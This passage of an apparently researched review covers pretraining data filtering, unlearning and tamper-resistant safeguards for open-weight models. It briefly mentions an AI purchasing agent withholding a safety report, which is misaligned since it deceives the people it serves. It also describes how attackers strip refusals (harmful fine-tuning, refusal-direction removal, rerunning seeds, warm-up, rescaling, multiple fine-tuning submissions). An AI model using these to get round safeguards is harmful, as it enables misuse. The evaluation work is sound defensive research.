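Other releases let outsiders study pretraining itself. Tice and colleagues published their models, filtered data and about 11 billion tokens of synthetic documents. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* released its 1.7- and 3-billion-parameter base models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, along with the pretraining corpus and copies saved during training. Researchers can compare those copies to find out when a model acquired a value, without paying for a training run. But anyone who changes training partway through must still pay for the rest of the run.

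### Is this a poor priority for outsiders?

One argument against outside pretraining research is that the $360,000 needed for four full runs could instead pay for hundreds of late-insertion experiments, or far more fine-tuning experiments. The four resulting models would still be well behind the frontier. Developers can also do the work themselves on better models, and Geodesic Research says developers already use alignment pretraining techniques in production. Geodesic acknowledged in its funding request that the work could fail because the early results might not carry over to larger models and more realistic tests, or because developers might change their training methods or never adopt the findings.

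The usual reply to concerns about cost is that midtraining removes most of the barrier. Geodesic Research, for example, is moving away from full pretraining because it found that midtraining "can do the job" and allows work on larger, more capable models. Developers also told it that a change to midtraining would be easier to adopt than one that requires training a model from scratch.

The costs support this reply for most questions. A group that can afford one full pretraining run could instead test many sets of documents, repeat each test with several seeds, and follow the models through later reinforcement learning. Outsiders also provide results that others can check, which developers' own reports often don't. Geodesic Research notes that Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* lacks the detail needed to replicate it. Baines and colleagues independently checked model spec midtraining without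 a full pretraining run.

Midtraining is still harder than ordinary fine-tuning. O'Brien of Geodesic Research says that effort, compute and the wait for results "all increase a bunch" compared with using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, or Tinker, a fine-tuning service. A small group without experienced engineers may therefore get more from fine-tuning, even if it can afford the compute.

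Midtraining experiments can't settle whether the advantage of an early start keeps growing with scale. Full pretraining runs at a few sizes could reveal a trend, and outside groups could do some of them with donated compute. A run a hundred times the size of those in *Alignment Pretraining* would occupy all of Isambard for about seventeen days, and the comparison would need at least two such runs. A test that large would probably have to come from a developer or a government.

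## Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the model

Developers can also control what a model knows by choosing its pretraining data. If a model never learns how to do something dangerous, an attacker gains much less by removing its refusals. Experiments since 2025 suggest that filtering a subject out of the training text is usually harder to reverse than suppressing the knowledge afterwards. Filtering still fails against someone with suitable text and a modest budget, and it doesn't prevent harm that requires no special knowledge.

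### Declining and not knowing

A model may fail to help with a dangerous project because it declines or because it doesn't know the answer. To be useful to an attacker, it has to comply and also be right:

$$P(\text{useful answer})=P(\text{complies})\times P(\text{correct}\mid\text{complies})$$

Refusal training makes a model less likely to comply with dangerous requests, but it does not change how likely the model is to be right when it complies. Suppose a model complies with 1% of dangerous requests and is right 80% of the time when it does. Its chance of giving useful help is 0.8%. If fine-tuning on a few harmful examples raises compliance to 90%, that chance rises to 72%. For a model that would be right only 5% of the time, the same attack raises the chance of useful help to 4.5%.

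A model that lacks hazardous knowledge still lacks it after an attacker disables its refusals, whether by fine-tuning the model, removing a refusal direction or writing the start of the reply. The attacker has to supply the missing knowledge to the model.

### Removing a subject before training

Data filtering removes text on a hazardous subject before training begins. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025; published at the International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) tested it on biology that could help someone make a weapon.

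The filter has two stages. The first searched the training text for key terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 biology documents. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. In the second stage, a small classifier read the rest and separated hazardous material from ordinary biology.

The classifier used about 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model, but this understates the time involved. The full filtering run occupied 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, which would cost about $13,000 at the October 2026 price used earlier, $4.50 per chip-hour. Training one of Tice and colleagues' models of the same size would cost $90,000. But a developer can reuse the filtered text for many models, and the cost of filtering depends on the amount of text, not on the size of the model trained on it.

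The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. They discarded every document in the main pretraining text that the keyword list flagged, 8.42% of the total. For midtraining, they filtered one model's data with the list alone and used the classifier for another to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. Both models and an unfiltered one for comparison had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens.

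WMDP-Bio, the usual test of weapons-related biology knowledge, can overstate what a model knows, because always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model scores each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no apparent loss of general knowledge or common sense.

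O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, whereas an attacker could undo earlier defences within several hundred steps or fewer.

### The price of teaching it back

An attack of ten thousand steps is cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one takes about ten hours on an H200 chip and costs about $50, assuming the attacker already has suitable text.

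Finding that text may be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP datasets and tests, which are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material, cost more than $200,000 to make. They expect truly hazardous text to be harder to assemble, but they don't know how good it would have to be. As a precaution, they did not publish the documents their filter removed.

Maiwald and colleagues tested data filtering on models that predict protein sequences, which developers typically release with open weights. They left a sensitive category of proteins out of the training data for models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Larger models lost more performance relative to unfiltered ones. But further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, for at most about $80 with the largest model. The cost rose with model size, which is encouraging, but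 it was almost nothing for the smallest models.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues that removing information does not guarantee slow relearning, and that the advantage measured in *Deep Ignorance* may be due to how the weights are represented. The attacks ran for only 293 updates, with three runs per setting, and at the end the filtered model still trailed the unfiltered one by 54% to 60% on questions held back from training. The paper casts doubt on the size of the advantage but doesn't show that it disappears.

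### More selective filters

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reports a 33% reduction in hazardous knowledge, measured as accuracy above chance. On four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, so filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 percentage points by which the unfiltered model beat chance. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly. However, the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to lose, and the team left open whether fine-tuning would restore what the filter had removed.

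Their search for a good filter shows how hard it is to judge one in advance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of harmful content, was the most accurate classifier on synthetic documents, but running it on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they chose a much smaller fine-tuned classifier. When they added Sonnet as a second step, the trained model's hazardous knowledge went up slightly, perhaps because real documents differ from the synthetic ones.

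All these filters discard whole documents, yet a news report about a war may contain only two sentences about a disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve related knowledge of biology. They tested two versions, and in both the model doesn't learn to predict medical tokens. One version leaves those tokens in the text as context, while the other replaces them with a placeholder.

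Both kinds of filtering were more effective in larger models, across sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

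After the same refusal training, the placeholder model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. This weighs against the worry that a filtered model would know too little about a subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford suggest that the placeholder model learns to separate familiar from unfamiliar text, which is easier than judging whether familiar words are toxic. The document-filtered model learned this distinction badly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

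### Why unlearning usually hides knowledge

Unlearning trains a finished model to lose knowledge it already has. This takes much less compute than training a new model, but the knowledge often remains in the weights. One leading method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal states on hazardous text towards a random direction and keeps those on other text close to their original values. A small change that scrambles the states on hazardous text can satisfy this objective without erasing what the model learned in pretraining. The model then gives wrong answers, but an attacker only has to reverse that small change to recover the knowledge.

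An experiment in *Deep Ignorance* supports this explanation. O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breakers, the method that redirects a model's internal states, to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on general Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression. The same fine-tuning did not improve the filtered models' scores, so the Wikipedia text had not taught the missing biology, and the model with circuit breakers must have retained it.

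Unlearning is weaker than data filtering in direct comparisons, but the size of the gap varies. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering with placeholders as after RMU, an unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The advantage of filtering depends heavily on how thorough the filter is.

### Storing knowledge where developers can delete it

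Knowledge localisation lets a model learn a hazardous subject but confines that knowledge to a small set of weights, which the developer can later delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, the researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units for biology. During training, they applied the gradient, which specifies how to adjust each weight, to different parts of the model depending on the text.

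| Training text | Weights used for prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Biology weights only |
| Labelled as another subject | General weights only | General weights only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The first row keeps labelled biology data from changing the general weights. The second trains the model to work without the biology weights, so it keeps its other abilities when the developer sets those weights to zero at the end of training.

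The method also works despite some labelling mistakes. Once labelled examples have specialised the reserved weights, unlabelled text on the same subject tends to update them too. In a smaller experiment, the researchers tried to remove Spanish from a bilingual model and left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it.

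A model trained with this method took 350 steps to relearn biology to the level of an ordinary model, the same as a model whose training data excluded biology and related sciences. After the unlearning method RMU, relearning took 50 steps. Training with this method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5% to 6%.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small group of units to every layer for each restricted subject. An 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. When the model trained on virology, it used both its general weights and the virology module to predict the text. Every batch updated the module, but only about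 half updated the general weights. When the model trained on general text, the software switched on a random module in a fifth of the batches, so that the model would work well whichever modules were present.

A developer can delete any combination of the four modules, which gives 16 versions of the model from one training run. Filtering requires a separate run for each version, so in a comparison of five versions, GRAM used a fifth as much compute as filtering.

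The researchers measured what remained after deletion with a compute ratio. Let $L(s)$ be the loss of an ordinary model on some subject after $s$ training steps, and let $\ell$ and $\ell_0$ be the final losses of the tested model and the ordinary one. Then

$$\text{compute ratio}=\frac{L^{-1}(\ell)}{L^{-1}(\ell_0)}$$

A ratio of 0.6 means the tested model predicts the subject as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. By this measure, deleting a module had about the same effect as leaving its subject out of the training data. This was true for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although the team trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes.

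GRAM also resisted a fine-tuning attack about as well as filtering did. The same attack mostly reversed MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a model's predictions on hazardous text as uncertain as possible. But the attack used only about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues say it represents a limited adversary, and they expect one with more resources to recover some of the knowledge.

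When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data, GRAM's compute ratio on deleted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. This clear advantage matters because real labels are never complete, but a ratio of 0.60 still leaves the model with a good deal of predictive ability on those subjects. The labels were also removed at random, whereas a real classifier is likely to miss the same kinds of document repeatedly. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

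A simpler method did nearly as well as GRAM in the main tests. It trains one model on filtered text and then adds each restricted subject through LoRA, a small set of extra weights. GRAM was better when several subjects were switched on together or when labels were missing, so its extra complexity may be worthwhile only in those cases. It is also unclear whether the separation would survive post-training. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

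### Separating dangerous science from useful science

The same knowledge can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon, so a filter always removes something useful. Chen and colleagues found that aggressive filtering mainly damaged the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. Shilov and colleagues report that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

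Losing useful data to filtering may matter more for larger models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studied filters that remove low-quality text, not hazardous text, and found that sufficiently large, well-trained models benefit from material that developers usually discard. A broad keyword filter could therefore reduce a frontier model's performance more than tests on small models suggest.

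Better classifiers would reduce these mistakes, but someone would still have to decide where legitimate science ends. Some hazardous abilities may also be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can separate them. Anthropic acknowledges this problem for both filtering and GRAM. Text can teach a dangerous skill without looking dangerous. For example, Rathi and Radford's classifier finds tokens about medicine, which are not necessarily the tokens that make a model better at medicine.

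Companies that keep their weights closed can partly avoid the problem by giving the public a model without the sensitive knowledge and giving approved researchers one that has it. With open weights, everyone gets the same model, so the developer has to decide for all users whether to include that knowledge.

### Ways around ignorance

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested the models with and without a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when given the passage. Circuit breakers made models much worse at using such passages, but every defence failed when the attacker combined fine-tuning with the passage.

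This matters most for models with search tools. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for the information gains little from having a model search for it. Their argument is convincing for a single fact, but less convincing for a project in which a capable model finds several papers, reconciles them and explains them to a beginner.

A strong enough model might also work out the missing knowledge. Larger models need fewer examples, so a few documents that slip past the filter could be enough. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that large models can extract useful information even from very noisy data. Rathi and Radford therefore warn that filtering may become less effective again in models much larger than those tested. They argue that such a model would have to reason at length about the forbidden subject, which would give monitoring software more to detect. But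 monitoring only helps if a company runs both the model and the monitor.

The favourable trends with size are relative, in that filtered models fall further behind unfiltered ones as both grow. Roland and colleagues note that their larger filtered models were still better in absolute terms than smaller ones at the subjects filtering was meant to remove. This absolute ability matters to an attacker more than the gap with an unfiltered model.

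Many kinds of harm require no special knowledge. The purchasing agent that withholds a safety report only needs to understand suppliers, reports and savings targets, and no developer could remove those subjects from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, from general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply. They tested models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text.

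Filtering might still influence such tendencies by changing the examples of AI behavior that a model learns from, as it did in Tice and colleagues' experiment, but the model would remain able to misbehave.

### What developers disclose

Developers say little about their filters. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned filtering harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, what method they used or how they checked the result. In 2026, Rathi and Radford wrote that most frontier developers use basic filtering for safety, and Maiwald and colleagues called the practice widespread. Both 2026 papers rely on developers' documents from 2024 and 2025.

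The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed or redacted personal data and filtered out "not safe for work" content, but left detection tailored to individual harms for future training. So a developer can truthfully claim to filter pretraining data for harmful content without having tried to remove knowledge of weapons. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release with open weights would need to know which subjects the filter covered and how the model performed on them after an attacker tried to teach it the filtered material.

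## Making safeguards hard to remove from the weights

When a developer publishes a model that contains hazardous knowledge, its safeguards have to survive retraining by anyone who downloads it. Since 2024, researchers have tried to make safeguards that do so by training models against simulated attacks or by making harmful training ruin the model. Independent testers have broken most of the defences they examined, and theoretical work from 2026 suggests that attackers can always undo one large class of them. A developer can instead assume that the safeguards will fail and measure how dangerous the model would be without them.

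### Resistance as a cost

Nobody can make published weights impossible to change, and an attacker with enough money could train a comparable model with no safeguards at all. Tamper resistance is therefore a cost: the data, compute and skill that an attacker needs before a safeguard fails. Let $a$ be an attack on released weights $\theta$, and let $H$ and $U$ measure how harmful and how useful the altered model is. The resistance of the model is then

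$$R(\theta)=\min_a\{\text{cost}(a):H(a(\theta))\ge h\ \text{and}\ U(a(\theta))\ge u\}$$

which is the price of the cheapest attack that makes the model harmful enough to matter (at least $h$) and leaves it able enough to be worth using (at least $u$).

A claim of resistance means little without all three quantities. "It withstood fine-tuning" could refer to ten steps or ten thousand. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares a well-stated claim to the rating of a burglar-resistant safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but gives no assurance about other tools or longer attacks.

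The usefulness condition excludes attacks that only appear to succeed. When Hossain and colleagues tuned an attack on Qwen3-8B purely for harmfulness, the model stopped refusing, but its score on a general knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. Defenders need a similar condition for the model they release, because overwriting any model's weights with random noise would make it perfectly resistant to attack but would also make it useless.

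The formula takes a minimum because an attacker needs only one method that works. An average over many attacks can look reassuring even if a few succeed completely.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). Their method starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. In each round of training, software fine-tunes a copy of the model for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures how much hazardous ability the copy has regained. It then adjusts the original model so that the same attack would achieve less. The objective is

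$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\bigl[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\bigr]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack. The first term penalises the harm that results, averaged over several kinds of attack. The second preserves ordinary abilities by penalising errors on harmless text and changes to the model's internal states there. The two constants $\lambda$ set the balance. Tracing the effect of every weight through all the steps of an attack would take too much computation, so TAR calculates the correction at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

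The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. An earlier approach trained the model to maximize the attacker's loss. The model learned to make that loss rise sharply for the first few steps and then let it fall. This shortcut is much like the one that ordinary safety training takes with the first words of a reply. For hazardous knowledge, TAR instead rewards the attacked copy for spreading its probabilities over many possible next tokens. With this loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

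Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table compares TAR with the unlearning method RMU by average accuracy on questions about weapons-related knowledge, where guessing scores 25%.

| Subject | No defence | RMU, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge lost with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 12.6 points |
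| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 11.7 points |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 7.5 points |

This was a large improvement over earlier methods, at a high price in general ability. TAR did much less for refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model, and conversation quality before any attack fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The researchers also acknowledged that protection varied when attackers used LoRA or learning rates unlike those in the simulations. (The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights.)

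### Making harmful training ruin the model

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, took a different approach with a method called SEAM. They accept that an attacker may retrain the model and try to ensure that doing so destroys its general ability. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient on harmless ones. If an attacker takes a small step of size $\eta$ to learn the harmful examples, the loss on harmless text changes by approximately

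$$\ell_b(\theta-\eta g_a)-\ell_b(\theta)\approx-\eta\,g_a^{\top}g_b$$

When the two gradients point in similar directions, harmful training also improves the model's other abilities or leaves them intact. When they point in opposite directions, the right-hand side is positive, so every step towards harmful behaviour makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM trains the model towards the second condition with the loss

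$$L=L_{\text{ul}}+\alpha L_{\text{up}}+\beta\cos(g_a,g_b)$$

The cosine is lowest when the gradients point in opposite directions. $L_{\text{ul}}$ makes harmful answers less probable, so an attacker has to take more steps and does more damage on the way. $L_{\text{up}}$ trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also keeps it stable during this process. Without the cosine term, the model kept its general ability after an attack, so that term seems to cause the collapse.

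SEAM lowered Llama-2-7B's average on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the released model could still learn harmless tasks. To test SEAM against unfamiliar attacks, Wang and colleagues used seven categories of harmful request to build the defence and the other seven to attack it. They measured harmfulness as the average score from a classifier.

| Attacker's learning rate | Harmfulness, no defence | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, SEAM |
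|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 27.1% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| 0.00005 | 78.5% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| 0.00008 | 79.2% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| 0.0001 | 79.6% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| 0.0002 | 77.5% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

Elsewhere, the paper defines a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general ability stays above 30%. The gentlest attack in the table barely met that standard.

Destroying the model is also a weaker deterrent than it sounds, because an attacker who ruins one copy still has the original download and can try again with different settings. Each failure wastes only one short training run. The standard attack in these experiments used only 1,000 harmful examples and 250 steps. Wang and colleagues tried some attacks designed to get around the defence, but they left for further work attacks that teach the model a specific harmful task while preserving its general ability. They also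 did not test very large models.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) tested two defences, TAR and SEAM, and reported that such defences are vulnerable to simple attacks.

### Running the same attack again

Doubts about TAR appeared within months of its release. The 2024 durability study by Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton and Google examined TAR and an earlier defence, RepNoise. A version of the TAR paper at the time claimed resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps and reported tests against 28 "adversaries".

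The team ran three of TAR's own attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. The best run of each attack raised accuracy on the biology questions above 60%, close to the undefended model's accuracy. The original results were within the range of these runs, so they were not wrong, but an attacker could get past the defence by trying a few more times.

The study also suggests why TAR had worked. In the attacks it resisted, the first steps produced very large gradients, which probably damaged the model before it could learn anything. A longer warm-up, in which the steps start small, removed most of this effect and made the attack succeed consistently. Warm-up had the opposite effect in the 2024 work on token depth, where it helped protect refusals during harmless fine-tuning.

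Fine-tuning TAR's model on text that excluded the hazardous biology restored most of its hazardous knowledge too, so TAR had hidden that knowledge without removing it. Qi and colleagues also objected that the headline figure for biology was an average over 28 adversaries, 20 of which used the same basic method on the same dataset with different settings.

### Testing many defences the same way

TAMPERBENCH, the 2026 benchmark on which all 21 open-weight models proved vulnerable, was partly a response to such disputes. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while the best result confirmed by other teams was several hundred steps. Eight of the benchmark's nine attacks change the weights, and the other alters the model's internal states while it runs. For each model and attack, software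 tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that stayed within a limit on how much ability the model could lose.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defences added by other researchers. Only TAR clearly reduced the worst result, by 0.12 on a 0-to-1 harmfulness scale. But even before an attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on the general knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. The harmfulness score depends partly on how specific and convincing an answer is, so some of TAR's advantage may come from the model being less capable.

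In a second experiment, the team applied seven defences to each of three models. None of the 21 resulting versions withstood the full set of attacks while remaining useful. With four of the defences, average harmfulness after malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended level on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' general knowledge scores to between 7% and 9%, yet average harmfulness still reached at least 0.70. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

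These results are strong evidence that the defences are poor ways to protect refusals, but they don't test TAR's main claim, which was about hazardous knowledge. The benchmark also left out SEAM, though it included SDD, which like SEAM tries to degrade a model during harmful training. SDD was one of the four defences that made almost no difference.

A comparison on hazardous knowledge gives a rough idea of how much TAR slows an attack. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, aiming for 60% correct answers on weapons-related biology questions. At the lowest learning rate, the TAR version was still at 31% after 510 steps. At ten times that rate, it passed 60% in about 66 steps. This was still a very short attack, though about three times as long as the 20 steps needed for the undefended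 model, which started out knowing more.

### Limits in theory

Rosati and colleagues argue that many defences work by slowing down learning, and that someone who holds the weights can speed it up again. A toy model with two weights, $p$ and $q$, and output $pq$ shows how rescaling weights can slow learning. Multiplying $p$ by 100 and dividing $q$ by 100 leaves the output unchanged but changes how it responds to training. For a small step, the change in the output is proportional to $p^2+q^2$, which is 2 when both weights are 1 and about 10,000 after the rescaling. The attacker's usual step is now far too large and overshoots. A much smaller step avoids this, but in a real network it may barely change most other weights.

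SpecDef, a defence in the same paper, does this deliberately. It multiplies the strongest effects of a few weight matrices by a large factor, then adds layers that cancel the change so the model behaves as before. When the factor was high enough, ordinary fine-tuning made the models collapse at every learning rate tested.

The researchers then proved that an informed attacker can undo defences of this kind. If $M$ is the largest factor by which any of the model's $n$ weight matrices can stretch its input, the attacker can reduce that factor to

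$$M^{1/k}$$

by adding at most $(k-1)n$ layers. With $M=10{,}000$ and $k=4$, it falls to 10, at the price of three extra layers for each original one. If the defender squares $M$, the attacker only has to double $k$. The defender can therefore increase the obstacle enormously, while the attacker's cost grows in proportion to the size of the enlarged model.

The theorem holds under standard assumptions about the network and covers only defences that work by slowing convergence. It is less clear how the theorem applies to SEAM, which aims mainly to make training destructive. Rosati and colleagues conclude that future work needs methods that do something other than slow learning down.

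Removing information about a forbidden task may not stop a model from quickly relearning it. In their later paper on removing information, Rosati and colleagues construct a simple model whose internal representation contains no information about a forbidden task, but which still recovers the task in a single training step. How quickly a model learns depends on how its outputs respond to changes in the weights, and a measure of what it currently knows doesn't determine this.

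Some defences work only if the attacker cannot easily remove them. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) adds a protective layer after the model's last one and assumes that nobody can remove it with negligible effort. The paper suggests merging the layer with neighbouring computations, so that separating them would require reconstruction or retraining. That may be possible, but the method's security would then depend on how hard the separation is, which also needs to be measured.

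### Assuming the safeguard will fail

A developer can avoid relying on any of these defences by attacking its own model before release. The developer removes the model's refusals, trains it for the most dangerous uses a capable attacker might pursue, and measures the result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI did this with its open-weight models.

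The question then becomes what happens once a safeguard is gone, rather than how long it will last. If the altered model gives an attacker little they couldn't already get elsewhere, shallow refusals are not a strong reason to withhold the weights. If it gives them a great deal, the developer can withhold the weights, or remove the hazardous knowledge and test again.

The "worst case" in such a test is only the worst result the testers managed to produce. Harmfulness after tampering varies with the attack and its settings, and the more than twenty attacks in TAR's original evaluation did not reveal how easily a few small changes would defeat it. Attackers also have more time than testers, because nobody can recall released weights, and methods invented years later can be applied to them. A developer therefore needs a margin of safety between the measured result and the level of danger it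 considers acceptable.

Few developers seemed to be rigorously testing what their models could do without safeguards in 2025. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which provides software for comparing models with and without their safeguards, found no sign in public disclosures that leading open-weight developers ran such tests comprehensively. Meta, for example, generally did not publish quantitative estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models.

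### Whether to keep trying

The main argument for more research is that open models have few other protections, since monitoring, account checks and request filters all depend on the developer running the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper, urges developers to invest in safeguards designed for open release, though it describes the existing ones as early-stage and technically demanding. Tamirisa and colleagues also argue that developers have a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and could be liable if anyone can easily turn their model to dangerous ends.

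One argument against this approach is that anyone who has the weights can inspect a defence and privately test attacks on it without limit. Only one skilled attacker needs to succeed, because they can then publish the altered weights for everyone else to download. A defence that would stop 99% of attackers may therefore stop very few of them if the remaining 1% share their work. More ambitious ideas, such as mathematically verifiable limits on what a model can do, have yet to work at the scale of leading models, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

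Sharing an altered model is most serious when the model could help cause a catastrophe, because a single leak is then enough. No published defence has done well enough in independent testing to justify releasing such a model on the basis of its tamper resistance. A developer considering release would do better to rely on worst-case tests and on leaving the dangerous knowledge out of the model.

Defences have better prospects against accidents, where a customer unintentionally weakens a model's refusals and has no reason to try to defeat the defence. One defended Llama in TAMPERBENCH averaged 0.26 for harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the undefended version. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. Tuning the settings of a defence called Booster lowered harmfulness under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on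 Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Every version of Booster they tuned still scored at least 0.82 under the full-strength attack.

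## Whether closed and secured weights make depth unnecessary

People can tamper with a model's safeguards when they hold its weights, so a developer that keeps the weights closed and secure can block most of these attacks, however shallow its safety training. Resistance to malicious retraining is therefore less urgent for closed models. But closed weights do little to stop a model from misbehaving when nobody is attacking it, as several of OpenAI's models did in 2026. They also keep a dangerous ability from attackers only until an open model has it, which has recently taken months.

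### The case for security first

The easiest ways to remove safety training are to fine-tune the model on harmful examples or delete a refusal direction, and both require control of the weights. If outsiders never get that control, they can't use these attacks or any later ones that also require it. Tamper-resistant training doesn't protect against every attack of this kind.

The argument is strongest as a dilemma. If the weights stay secret, a model doesn't need to resist tampering, and if they leak, the defences available today would barely slow the thief. In terms of probability,

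$$P(\text{safeguard removed})=P(\text{attacker gets weights})\times P(\text{removal succeeds}\mid\text{has weights})$$

Suppose the weights have a 10% chance of leaking, and a thief who gets them has a 99% chance of undoing the safety training, for a total risk of 9.9%. Halving the chance of a leak through better security would cut the risk to about 5%, while a defence that stops one thief in ten would cut it only to about 9%. With figures like these, a developer should spend its next dollar on security.

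The conclusion that deeper training is unnecessary depends on five premises:

1. Only outsiders threaten the safeguard.
2. Outsiders cannot retrain a closed model.
3. Nobody steals the weights.
4. The developer's own later training preserves safety.
5. Open models of similar ability do not soon follow.

### Customers who retrain a closed model

Closed weights alone don't prevent retraining, since Qi and colleagues broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service.

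The company can screen customers' data before training on it, but a screen for harmful text would have missed both the obedient-agent examples and the everyday instructions in that study. Attackers can also submit more than one dataset. If each gets past the screen with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a screen catches 95% of malicious datasets and attempts are independent, an attacker who submits twenty has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from rejections, but the company can also close an account after the first few rejections.

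The company has more control after screening. It can limit how much fine-tuning changes the first tokens of the model's replies, start training slowly, test the customer's copy, and monitor that copy's replies with a classifier like the one from Zhang and colleagues, which remained effective after harmful fine-tuning. A carefully run service can therefore prevent most malicious retraining, and a company that doubts its checks can offer fine-tuning only to vetted customers.

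### Theft and RAND's security levels

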